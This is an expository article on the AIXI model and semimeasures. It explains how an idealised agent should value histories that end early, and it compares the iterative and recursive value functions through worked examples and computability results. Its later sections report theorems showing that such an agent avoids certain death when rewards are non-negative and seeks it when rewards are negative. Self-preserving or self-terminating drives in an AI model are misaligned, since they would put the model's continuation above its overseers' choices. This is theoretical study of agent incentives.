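# How to value histories that end early when an agent's beliefs do not predict the whole future

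## Agents, histories and beliefs that predict only part of the future

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. The agent has unlimited computing power and begins with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build such an agent, but the model is exact enough for proofs, so theorists use it to work out what a very general agent would do and why.

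Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output. For example, a program may predict ten steps of the future and then halt, or loop forever without predicting an eleventh. To compare plans, the agent needs a value for every history to which it gives some probability, including those that end early. The goal of maximising reward does not determine what value a history that ends early should have. Researchers have proposed several rules for assigning one, and the choice of rule can change what the agent does.

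### Actions, percepts and rewards

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move its motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ of actions and percepts is called the history, and it may be finite or infinite.

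A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or probabilities for it, after every finite history. The policies in the example below are deterministic. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the possible next percepts for every history and next action. These probabilities may depend on the whole history. Most practical reinforcement learning assumes that the latest percept and action contain all the relevant information, but AIXI does not. Given a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, multiplying the probabilities step by step gives the probability of any finite history, usually written $\nu^\pi$.

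The rewards in an endless history can add up to infinity, so the reward $r_t$ at step $t$ is multiplied by a discount weight $\gamma_t$, and the weights must have a finite sum. The discounted total, $\sum_t \gamma_t r_t$, is called the return. With the weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/8. These weights add up to 1, so a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1. If every history goes on for ever, the value of a policy is its expected return.

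AIXI does not know which environment it faces. It therefore averages over all the candidates:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu .$$

The conventional weight $w_\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that picks out $\nu$ from a fixed list of all the candidates. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight away from the environments that made them improbable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines AIXI as the agent whose policy is optimal for this universal mixture $\xi$. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior weights, though AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

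### Probabilities with a remainder

In ordinary probability theory, the probability of a history equals the sum of the probabilities of its possible one-step continuations. For example, the probability that a binary sequence begins with 01 equals the probability that it begins with 010 plus the probability that it begins with 011. A function with this property, and with the value 1 on the empty string $\epsilon$, is a measure.

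A semimeasure satisfies a weaker condition. Its value on the empty string is at most 1, and for every finite string $x$

$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} \nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. The number $\nu(x)$ is still the probability that the sequence begins with $x$, which is easy to confuse with the probability that the sequence is $x$ and nothing more. The second quantity is the gap between the two sides of the inequality:

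$$L_\nu(x) \;=\; \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa).$$

This gap is the semimeasure loss at $x$. In a measure it is zero everywhere.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the definition with a small binary example. Let $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$, and let $\nu(x) = 2^{-\ell-1}$ for every longer string $x$ of length $\ell$. The strings 0 and 1 then have probability 1/4 each, so 1/2 is lost at the empty string. No probability is lost at longer strings. For example, 00 and 01 have probability 1/8 each, which sums to the 1/4 assigned to 0. Half of the probability is therefore on the empty string, and the other half is spread evenly over the infinite sequences.

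A simple machine can behave this way. Suppose a computer reads coin flips and writes symbols on a tape, one after another, with no way to erase them. If the first flip is tails, it loops forever without writing anything. If the first flip is heads, it copies all the later flips onto the tape. The probability that its output begins with a given string of length $\ell > 0$ is one half times $2^{-\ell}$, as in the example. Computer scientists call a device with this kind of one-way output a monotone Turing machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes how probability "gets lost" whenever such a machine, on some inputs, writes a finite string and then no more. Halting and looping have the same effect here because both leave a finite string on the tape. Someone who sees only the tape can't tell whether the machine has halted, is looping or is just slow.

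For an agent, the loss is often more convenient to state per step. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines the per-step loss as 1 minus the sum of the conditional probabilities of all possible next percepts, given the history so far and the agent's next action. This is the probability that no percept arrives. Multiplying it by the probability of reaching that history recovers $L_\nu(x)$, provided that the policy fixes the next action.

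### Why a universal agent cannot simply leave them out

Restricting the list of hypotheses to programs that predict forever does not work. Explaining why requires two notions of computability that lie between "a program can compute it" and "no program can".

A function is lower semicomputable if some program produces, for each input, an endless series of guesses that never decrease and that converge to the right value. Stopping the program early gives a lower bound, but no way to tell how far it is below the right value. One example is the function that is 1 for programs that eventually halt and 0 for all others. The guess for a given program stays at 0 while that program runs and changes to 1 if it halts, so a 0 after a million steps leaves open whether the program will halt later.

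A function is limit computable if a program's successive guesses converge to the right value, though they may move up and down on the way. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any time to give a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the right value if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They think a model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything beyond that.

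The universal mixture is lower semicomputable because one can run all the candidate programs in parallel and add up the weighted probability of their output so far, and more running time can only increase this total. The mixture's predictions are ratios, such as $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$ in the simpler case without actions. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise with running time, so the estimated ratio can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter report that these conditional probabilities are limit computable and no better than that.

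All this depends on having a list of the hypotheses. Listing every lower semicomputable semimeasure is straightforward, because each one corresponds to a monotone machine and one can list the machines. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper measures, the hypotheses that never stop. Given any ordinary program $q$, one can build a predictor that runs $q$ one step at a time, writes a 0 after each step, and writes nothing more if $q$ halts. The predictor keeps writing forever exactly when $q$ never halts. An algorithm that separated the endless predictors from the rest would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

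There is not even a more modest list, one that misses some of the endless programs but still contains at least one program for every computable measure, and no defective ones. If there were, a program could compute the mixture to any accuracy by working far enough down the list, and the mixture would in time learn to predict every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable predictor can do this. In Sterkenburg's streamlined version of the argument, one computes the supposed predictor's probabilities for the first symbol, writes down a symbol to which it gave at most one half, and then does the same for each later symbol. The resulting sequence is computable, because this recipe computes it, yet the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half.

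Putnam's recipe fails against the universal mixture over semimeasures because it needs final probabilities, and the mixture only supplies approximations from below. A probability that stands at 0.4 may still rise past one half, so there is never a safe moment to write the next symbol. The mixture escapes the recipe only because some probability is missing. In a proper measure, the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so rising lower bounds on all the other strings give a falling upper bound on the string in question. A measure that can be approximated from below (a lower semicomputable measure) is therefore fully computable, and Putnam's recipe would work against it. Martin and colleagues conclude that the halting problem rules out a lower semicomputable measure that is universal for the computable measures.

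Semimeasures are therefore unavoidable only if a computer must be able to approximate the agent's beliefs from below. Sterkenburg is sceptical of this requirement. He argues that without it, we can use the plain mixture over all computable measures, which learns every computable sequence and has no missing probability. Its assumption that a computable measure generates the data also seems more natural to him than an assumption about semimeasures, which he sees mainly as a formal device for getting a class of hypotheses that contains its own mixture. The objection is fair, but the alternative also has a drawback. Leike and Hutter found that, for some choices of universal machine, removing the contribution of every program with finite output leaves a universal prior that is not even limit computable. In those cases, no program could approach an agent with those beliefs through successive approximations.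 Anyone who wants AIXI to remain a limit that real programs could approach therefore has a strong reason to keep semimeasures, and then has to decide how to value their finite histories.

### One probability measure for finite and infinite histories

Expected values normally require probabilities that add up to 1. A semimeasure over infinite sequences provides them only when finite strings also count as outcomes.

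The definition of the loss can be turned around to read $\nu(x) = L_\nu(x) + \sum_a \nu(xa)$. Applying this again to each $\nu(xa)$, and repeating until the strings are $n$ symbols longer than $x$, gives

$$\nu(x) \;=\; \sum_{|y|<n} L_\nu(xy) \;+\; \sum_{|y|=n} \nu(xy).$$

The first sum is the total probability lost within the next $n$ steps, and the second is the probability that remains after them. As $n$ grows, the first sum never decreases and the second never increases. The limit of the second sum is the probability of beginning with $x$ and never stopping.

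Wyeth and Hutter turn this piece of accounting into a theorem. Let $\nu$ be a semimeasure with $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$. Then there is exactly one ordinary probability measure $P$ on the finite and infinite sequences together for which

$$\nu(x) \;=\; \sum_{y} P(xy) \;+\; P(\text{infinite sequences that begin with } x)$$

holds for every finite $x$, where $y$ runs over all finite strings, the empty one included. The probability of a single finite string under this measure is its loss:

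$$P(x) = L_\nu(x).$$

In the binary example, the empty string has probability $P(\epsilon) = 1/2$, every other finite string has probability 0, and the infinite sequences together have probability 1/2. The proof is a routine use of Carathéodory's extension theorem, which extends probabilities from simple sets to complicated ones. The condition $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$ is only a minor restriction. If AIXI's weights add up to less than 1, dividing the mixture by its value at $\epsilon$ makes the condition hold, and this constant factor doesn't change how policies compare.

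The correspondence is older than the theorem. Leike mentions it in his thesis and cites a textbook by Li and Vitányi and Hay's *Universal Semimeasures* (2007). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it more concretely, by adding an end marker to the alphabet that repeats forever once a sequence has stopped. Every sequence is then infinite, the end marker takes up exactly the probability that was missing, and the defective distribution becomes an ordinary one.

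Wyeth and Hutter also use $P$ to extend $\nu$ from beginnings of sequences to arbitrary sets of infinite sequences. The probability $P$ gives to a finite string $x$ counts towards a set only if the set contains every infinite continuation of $x$. In the binary example, the sequences that begin with 0 get 1/4 and those that begin with 1 get 1/4, but the two groups together get 1. The extra 1/2 is the probability of the empty string, which counts only towards the set of all infinite sequences because no smaller set contains every continuation of it.

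To apply the theorem to an agent, we must first fix its policy. An environment assigns probabilities to percepts given actions, but not to the actions themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's mixture, taken as a function of whole histories, is therefore not a semimeasure, because summing over the actions would count each of them at full probability. Once a policy $\pi$ is fixed, each complete cycle of action and percept is treated as one symbol, $\nu^\pi$ is a semimeasure over these symbols, and the theorem supplies its measure $P$. A finite history $x$ then consists only of complete cycles. It ends because the agent acted once more and received no percept, and that last action is not part of $x$.

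Now let $u$ be a utility function, which assigns a number to every history, finite or infinite. The value of a policy is the expectation of $u$ under $P$:

$$V^\pi \;=\; \sum_{x\ \text{finite}} P(x)\,u(x) \;+\; \int_{\text{infinite histories}} u \, dP .$$

The first term sums over the ways the history can end, weighting the utility of each by its probability. The second is the usual expected utility over endless histories, for which the return $\sum_t \gamma_t r_t$ is the natural choice of $u$. No choice is equally natural for finite histories. The theorem determines the probability of each ending, but not its utility or its meaning. Some authors interpret $P(x)$ as the probability that the agent dies, while others interpret it as a part of the future that the agent's beliefs do not predict, and that a set of probability distributions would describe better than a single one.

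For the universal mixture, the probabilities $P(x)$ are also hard to approximate. $P(x)$ is $\xi^\pi(x)$ minus the total probability of its continuations, and the approximations to both can rise, so the estimate of $P(x)$ can fall as well as rise. For example, a program that has written nothing for a long time seems to have stopped, but if it then writes another symbol, some probability moves from the finite history to a longer one. The informal essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* points out that the probability of a finite history is not lower semicomputable. Arbitrary utilities for endings can therefore make the value of a policy harder to approximate.

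### The risky-action environment

Wyeth and Hutter also give an example small enough to compute by hand. They call it the "perilous" environment, though "risky-action environment" describes it better. The agent has two actions, and its observations are always empty. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the history ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. The agent knows all of this, so the example involves no learning or incomputable numbers and leaves open only how to value the histories that end.

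Policy A always takes action 1. No probability is ever lost, so $P$ assigns probability 1 to a single infinite history with a reward of 1 at every step.

Policy B always takes action 2. Each step succeeds with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the agent completes at least $n$ steps with probability $2^{-n}$. Let $x_n$ be the history with exactly $n$ complete steps. Its probability is the loss at that point:

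$$P(x_n) = 2^{-n} - 2^{-(n+1)} = 2^{-(n+1)}.$$

| Complete steps $n$ | Probability of getting at least this far | Probability of ending exactly here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The last column sums to 1 if continued forever. An endless run of 2s would have a return of 2, but its probability is the limit of $2^{-n}$, which is zero. On average the agent completes one step before the history ends. Under an intermediate policy, where the agent takes action 2 once and then always takes action 1, the empty history has probability 1/2 and an infinite one has probability 1/2, as in the binary example.

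Put into the general formula, policy A has the value 1. It has no endings, so no utility for endings can alter that figure. For policy B the integral over infinite histories vanishes and only the sum is left:

$$V^B \;=\; \tfrac12 u(x_0) + \tfrac14 u(x_1) + \tfrac18 u(x_2) + \tfrac1{16} u(x_3) + \cdots$$

The agent prefers the risky policy exactly when this weighted average of the utilities of its endings is greater than 1.

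## Counting only the histories that never end

The oldest value rule for an AIXI with an endless future gives all of these endings, $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on, a utility of zero. Endings don't appear explicitly in its formula, so one has to work out a limit to see the zeros. Hutter published the rule in his 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, and later authors call it the iterative value function.

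### From a fixed lifetime to an endless one

Many of Hutter's calculations concern an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. To value a plan, the agent lists every history of length $m$ that the plan could produce, adds up the rewards in each, and weights each total by the history's probability. His overview *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also gives a recursive method, which starts at the last step and works backwards. With ordinary probabilities, the two methods give the same answer. Hutter keeps $m$ finite in the overview because this "avoids various technical and philosophical problems".

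For an endless future, the 2005 definition keeps the first method and lets $m$ grow:

$$V^\pi_{\text{it}} \;=\; \lim_{m\to\infty}\; \sum_{h\,:\,|h|=m} \nu^\pi(h) \sum_{k=1}^{m} \gamma_k\, r_k(h).$$

Here $h$ runs over the histories with $m$ complete steps, and $r_k(h)$ is the $k$-th reward in $h$. Leike and Hutter also divide by the sum of the discount weights, which changes nothing when the weights are $2^{-t}$. They consider the definition a natural way to adapt minimax, the standard search method for two-player games such as chess, to environments that involve chance.

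The case $m = 2$ shows what goes wrong with a semimeasure. The formula multiplies the first reward by the probability of each two-step history. If the probabilities of the possible second percepts add up to 1, summing over these histories gives the probability of the first step, and the first reward gets its full weight. In a semimeasure, the sum is smaller by the loss at the one-step history, so the first reward gets too little weight. The formula leaves out the first reward in cases where the first percept arrives but the second does not.

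The same thing happens at every horizon. A history that ends after five steps contributes its rewards to the sum as long as $m$ is at most 5, and at $m = 6$ it drops out, along with everything the agent earned in it. As $m$ grows, every finite history drops out sooner or later. The histories that get past step $m$ and end later don't make up for this, because their total probability shrinks to zero and their returns are bounded. The limit is therefore

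$$V^\pi_{\text{it}} \;=\; \int_{\text{infinite histories}} \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \; dP .$$

This is the general formula with $u(x) = 0$ for every finite history $x$. This rule is much harsher than adding nothing after the end, because the ending also cancels the rewards the agent has already received.

The notation differs between sources. In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter write $V$ for the iterative value and $W$ for the recursive value, which keeps the rewards received before an ending. Leike swaps the two letters in his 2016 thesis and says so in a footnote, but the thesis's proof of the example below still uses $V$ for the iterative value.

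### A certain reward that counts for nothing

Leike and Hutter's Proposition 19 shows the consequence for an agent that knows its environment and chooses between two actions at the first step. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action $\beta$ gives a small positive reward $\varepsilon$, and the environment continues forever with no further reward.

For action $\alpha$, the sum at $m = 1$ is $\gamma_1$, the discounted value of a reward of 1. No second percept arrives, so from $m = 2$ onward there are no histories to sum over, and the sum and its limit are 0. For action $\beta$, the sum is $\gamma_1\varepsilon$ at every horizon. The agent therefore takes $\beta$, even if $\varepsilon$ is one millionth and $\alpha$ would give a million times the reward.

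Leike and Hutter conclude that an agent with this value function does not maximise expected reward. I find it hard to see a way around that conclusion — 

the reward of 1 is certain to arrive, whatever one believes about what comes after it. Someone who reads an ending as the agent's death and someone who reads it as a gap in the agent's predictions can agree on that much. The essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* makes the same complaint, that an agent should get credit for what it earns before the percepts stop.

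The preference also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, action $\alpha$ still scores 0, but action $\beta$ now leads to an endless series of negative rewards, so the agent takes $\alpha$. Leike and Hutter note that in an environment that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policies.

### Weighting by survival without dividing by it

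Leike and Hutter say that the iterative value "conditions on surviving forever". It does count only the histories that continue forever, but it does not divide by the probability of surviving, as an ordinary conditional expectation would. For action $\alpha$ that probability is zero, so a conditional expectation would be undefined, and the iterative value is 0.

The difference matters in the risky-action environment, where action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the history half the time. The iterative sums for the two policies are as follows.

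| Horizon $m$ | Policy A (always action 1) | Policy B (always action 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 7/32 |
| 4 | 15/16 | 15/128 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

The policies tie at the first horizon. After that, policy B's sum falls, because each step halves the probability that the history has not ended and adds too little reward to compensate. The sum tends to 0, even though the agent collects a reward of 2 at least once with probability 1/2.

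Another policy uses action 2 at the first step and action 1 from then on. If the agent survives the first step, its return is 3/2. The iterative value counts histories that end as zero, so it multiplies this return by the survival probability of 1/2 and gives 3/4, and the agent prefers policy A. Dividing by the survival probability would bring the value back to 3/2, and the agent would take action 2, ignoring the risk.

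Postponing the risk lowers the plan's value. If the agent plans to take action 2 only at step $t$, the value is $(1 + 2^{-t})/2$, which is about 0.5005 for $t = 10$. At that step the extra reward has almost no weight, but an ending would still cancel the nine rewards before it.

That calculation is made from the first step, and the agent may rank its options differently later. Leike and Hutter's formula for the value after a given history counts only the rewards still to come, so an early end no longer forfeits the rewards already collected. Suppose that step 1 always gives a reward of 1. At step 2 the agent chooses between a safe option, which gives 0.2 at every step from then on, and a gamble, which ends the history half the time and otherwise gives 0.8 at every step. With the usual weights, the safe plan is worth $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ at the start and the gamble is worth $(0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45$.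 At step 2 the first reward no longer counts, so the safe option is worth 0.1 and the gamble 0.2. An agent that planned to take the safe option now gambles, although it has learned nothing new.

### Why no program can approach the rule in general

Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an environment can really end. They reject the iterative value mainly because it can make even near-optimal behaviour impossible to compute by successive approximations.

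Discounting normally lets a program ignore distant rewards. With the weights $2^{-t}$, the rewards after step 20 add up to less than a millionth, so if a computable environment never ends, a program can leave them out and still get a nearly correct value. Under the iterative rule, an ending at any step, even step one billion, reduces the value of the whole history to zero, so there is no step after which the program can safely stop checking for an ending.

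This means that an environment's later steps can encode very hard questions. For example, a program halts on every input if for every input $t$ there is a number $k$ such that the program halts on $t$ within $k$ steps. Logicians call questions of the form "does every $t$ have a $k$ that passes a computable check?" $\Pi^0_2$ questions. Whether a program halts on one particular input is limit computable, but $\Pi^0_2$ questions in general are not. A policy is $\Pi^0_2$-hard if one could use it to answer all $\Pi^0_2$ questions, so such a policy can't be limit computable.

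To prove that near-optimal policies can be this hard, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like the universal mixture $\xi$ until a particular pattern of observations poses question number $n$. The agent then has two options:

- Action $\alpha$ pays 1/2 at every step forever.
- Action $\beta$ pays 1 at every step for as long as a computable check keeps succeeding. Before each payment, the environment's program searches for the next $k$ that the question requires. If there is no such $k$, the search never finishes and no further percept arrives.

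If the answer is yes, action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1 forever and is worth twice as much as action $\alpha$. If the answer is no, the history ends and action $\beta$ is worth nothing, no matter how many rewards it gave before then. The environment is still lower semicomputable, since its program only has to carry out the searches.

To make this environment affect AIXI's choice, Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives the environment a weight of 1/2 and $\xi$ a weight of 1/8. The values of the two actions differ by 1/2 in this environment, so it contributes a difference of 1/4 to the mixture. The rest of the mixture can change that difference by at most 1/8, so the better action's value is always higher by at least 1/8. Any policy whose value is always within 1/9 of the best must therefore take that action, and its choice reveals the answer.

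The result concerns a specially designed mixture and doesn't show that every universal mixture causes the same problem. For an arbitrary one, Leike and Hutter prove only that AIXI is not computable. The problem is also limited, because a program with access to an oracle for the halting problem could always approach a near-optimal policy. But the iterative value can't guarantee that every universal machine avoids the problem.

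A fixed lifetime removes the difficulty, since the program then only has to consider endings before step $m$, and near-optimal iterative AIXI becomes limit computable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "only limit-computable" in a passage about an agent with a finite lifetime. The 2015 result shows that this description does not hold for the iterative definition with an endless future. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to the same cause as one they found when they removed every program with finite output from the universal prior. Both constructions require knowing which outputs go on forever.

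### What the agent will give up to avoid an ending

The iterative agent will take a single gamble with a survival probability of 1/2 if it more than doubles the return on the histories that survive. But suppose a policy gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each time. The probability of surviving $n$ steps is $(1 - 10^{-6})^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the agent values the policy at 0. It therefore prefers a policy that gives a reward of one billionth at every step and never ends. It does so even though, with the weights $2^{-t}$, nearly all of the return comes from the first twenty steps, which the first policy would almost certainly survive.

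A policy has value only if its chances of ending at each step shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Chances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on leave a positive probability of surviving forever. With chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero, so the policy has no value however much reward it collects.

If no policy can survive forever, this extreme caution turns into indifference. An agent that knows its history will end at step 100 whatever it does gives every policy the value 0, so it has no reason to prefer 99 steps of maximum reward to 99 steps of no reward. AIXI averages over many environments, and any environment where the history is certain to end under every policy adds zero to every policy's value. AIXI therefore chooses its actions as if it had ruled out such environments, even if it considers them very probable.

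## Keeping past rewards and adding nothing after the end

An agent that knows its history will end at step 100 still has 99 rewards to gain or lose. The recursive value function counts them. Suppose the history $h$ has $t-1$ complete steps and the policy's next action is $a_t$. The value of the policy $\pi$ from that point on is

$$V^\pi(h) \;=\; \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h a_t)\,\bigl(\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V^\pi(h a_t e_t)\bigr), \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

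The number $\Gamma_t$ is the total discount weight from step $t$ onwards. Dividing by it keeps every value on the scale of a single reward, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has value 1 at any point in the history. With the weights $2^{-t}$, the next reward has half of the remaining weight and all later rewards together have the other half, so the bracket divided by $\Gamma_t$ is $(r_t + V^\pi(h a_t e_t))/2$.

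If the environment may stop at step $t$, the probabilities in the sum add up to less than 1. The sum has no term for the missing probability, so stopping adds no reward. Stopping also does not take away earlier rewards, because the rewards before step $t$ do not appear in the formula.

Leike and Hutter proposed this definition for endless futures to fix the iterative one, modelling it on a formula in Hutter's 2005 book. It has since become the usual choice. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses it as its only definition of value, and Wyeth and Hutter call it the standard value function.

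### What a finite history is worth

Inserting the formula into itself again and again gives the value at the start of the history as one long sum. With $\Gamma_1 = 1$,

$$V^\pi_{\text{rec}} \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma_k \sum_{h\,:\,|h|=k} \nu^\pi(h)\, r_k(h).$$

This formula multiplies the $k$-th reward by the probability that it arrives, where the iterative rule uses the probability of a longer history.

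The utility of a finite history follows from this sum. We can split each $\nu^\pi(h)$ into the probabilities of the separate finite and endless histories that begin with $h$, and collect the terms that belong to each one. A history $x$ that stops after $n$ complete steps begins with its own first step, its own first two steps and so on up to $n$, so it collects its first $n$ rewards and no others:

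$$u(x) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma_k r_k .$$

The value of an endless history is its full return. Rearranging the sum in this way is valid because the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum.

This utility removes the odd results of the iterative rule. The table compares the two rules on three plans, using the weights $2^{-t}$.

| Plan | Iterative value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
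| Reward 1 at step 1, then a certain end | 0 | 1/2 |
| Reward 1 at every step, with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each time | 0 | about 0.999998 |
| Reward 1 for 99 steps, then a certain end | 0 | $1 - 2^{-99}$ |

In the first row, a competing plan that gives a reward of one millionth once and then zero forever has a value of half a millionth under either rule. The recursive agent takes the reward of 1. When the environment is a proper measure, histories are infinite with probability 1, so the two rules agree.

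The recursive agent also keeps to its plans. In the earlier example, the agent gets 1 at the first step and then chooses between a safe 0.2 at every step and a gamble, which ends the history half the time and otherwise pays 0.8. The iterative agent planned to play safe but then gambled. For the recursive agent, the gamble is worth $0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7$ at the start, against 0.6 for the safe plan, and it is still worth more at step 2. The first reward adds 0.5 to every continuation, including the one that stops at once, so it cancels when the agent compares plans.

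### The safe policy wins, 1 to 2/3

In the risky-action environment, policy A always takes the safe action and has value 1. Policy B always takes the risky action, which gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the history before the reward arrives. The utilities of the histories that end early under policy B are now known.

| Complete steps $n$ | Probability of ending here | Rewards kept, $u(x_n)$ | Product |
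|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3/2 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 7/4 | 7/64 |

The last column adds up to 2/3. The calculation is quicker reward by reward. The $k$-th reward arrives with probability $2^{-k}$ and has the weight $2^{-k}$, so

$$V^B \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-k}\cdot 2^{-k} \;=\; 2\cdot\tfrac13 \;=\; \tfrac23 ,$$

which is the figure that Wyeth and Hutter give. The agent plays safe.

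The safe action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and the risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, so their expected immediate rewards are equal. But the risky action also halves the agent's chance of having a future. As long as that future has positive value, the safe action is better at every step, so policy A is the best policy here.

The agent also played safe under the iterative rule, but the two rules give very different values to a risk taken late. Suppose the agent takes action 2 only at step $t$ and action 1 at every other step. The recursive value of this plan is $1 - 2^{-(t+1)}$, which is 3/4 for $t = 1$ and about 0.9995 for $t = 10$. The iterative value at $t = 10$ is only about 0.5005.

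### An ending and a death state with reward zero

An agent that stops receiving percepts adds nothing more to its total reward, just like an agent that lives forever with a reward of 0 at every step. Martin and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem.

They begin with two definitions of death. In the first, the agent dies at step $t$ if the environment sends no percept after action $a_t$. The agent is a function from histories to actions, so without the percept it has no input and cannot act again. In the second, the agent enters a death state, in which the environment returns the same percept at every later step whatever the agent does. The reward in that percept determines how bad dying is.

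To connect the two definitions, they convert any environment $\mu$ into a new one, $\mu'$, as follows:

- Add one new percept, the death percept, which $\mu$ never produces.
- Leave the probabilities of all the old percepts unchanged as long as the death percept has not appeared.
- Give the death percept the probability that $\mu$ loses at that step.
- Once the death percept has appeared, repeat it forever with probability 1.
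- Set its reward to 0.

The probabilities in $\mu'$ add up to 1 at every step, so $\mu'$ is a proper measure. In the risky-action environment, for example, action 2 now gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends the agent to the death state. If the agent succeeds once and then dies, its rewards are 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, with a discounted total of 1, which is also the utility of $x_1$ in the table above.

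Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues states that every policy has the same recursive value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$ after every history of ordinary percepts. The proof divides the expected rewards in $\mu'$ into two groups. Rewards that come with ordinary percepts have the same probabilities as in $\mu$, and rewards that come with the death percept are all zero. (Strictly, the policy must also say what to do after a death percept, but those actions have no effect.)

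Their printed formula for $\Gamma_t$ mistakenly sums the discount weights from step 1 to step $t$ instead of from step $t$ onwards. With the weights $2^{-t}$, the printed version would give a steady reward of 1 a value of 2 before the first step and 2/3 before the second. The theorems still hold after the correction, because $\Gamma_t$ only divides all the values at a given step by the same positive number.

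The equivalence does not hold for the iterative rule. In the original risky-action environment, the iterative rule gives policy B a value of 0. In the converted environment, every history is endless, so the iterative rule agrees with the recursive rule and gives 2/3. Adding a death state to the environment can therefore make an iterative agent behave like a recursive one without changing its value function.

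The reward of 0 is a separate part of this construction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also moves missing probability to an extra symbol that repeats forever, but does not assign the symbol a reward. It uses the symbol to measure how far apart two semimeasures' predictions are and to prove that a Bayesian mixture's predictions converge to the true ones. Assigning the symbol a reward of 0 would give the recursive value.

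In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter write that the missing probability can be read as the end of the environment or the death of the agent, and that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". They regard semimeasures mainly as a technical trick. The formula is the same under both readings, but it values the missing future at zero. The position of zero on the reward scale can therefore affect the agent's behaviour, which it would not do if histories never ended.

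### When the agent avoids an ending and when it seeks one

Martin and colleagues examine how that zero affects AI$\mu$, an agent that knows its true environment $\mu$ and maximises the recursive value. If an action leads to certain immediate death, no percept follows it, so every term in the value formula is zero and the action is worth exactly 0. The agent therefore compares 0 with the value of its other options.

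Their Theorem 7 shows that AI$\mu$ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that rewards are bounded and non-negative and that after every history at least one action has a value other than zero. With non-negative rewards, a value other than zero must be positive, so some action is always better than dying. The assumption about values excludes only cases where every action is worth 0 and the agent therefore has no reason to prefer one over another.

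Theorem 8 assumes that rewards are bounded and negative. AI$\mu$ then takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available. Death has value 0, and every other action has negative value because it gives some chance of another percept, and so of another negative reward. Martin and colleagues describe the change as a shift of the reward range from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$. The second range includes 0, so an action followed by a reward of 0 at every step would tie with death. The theorem avoids this tie by requiring every reward to be below 0.

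Theorem 7 covers only endings that are certain and immediate. An agent with non-negative rewards may still accept a large reward followed by a certain ending one step later, as the agent did in the first row of the earlier table. It may also take a good gamble that risks an ending. Martin and colleagues therefore go further than their proof when they summarise the theorem as showing that the standard agent will try to avoid death.

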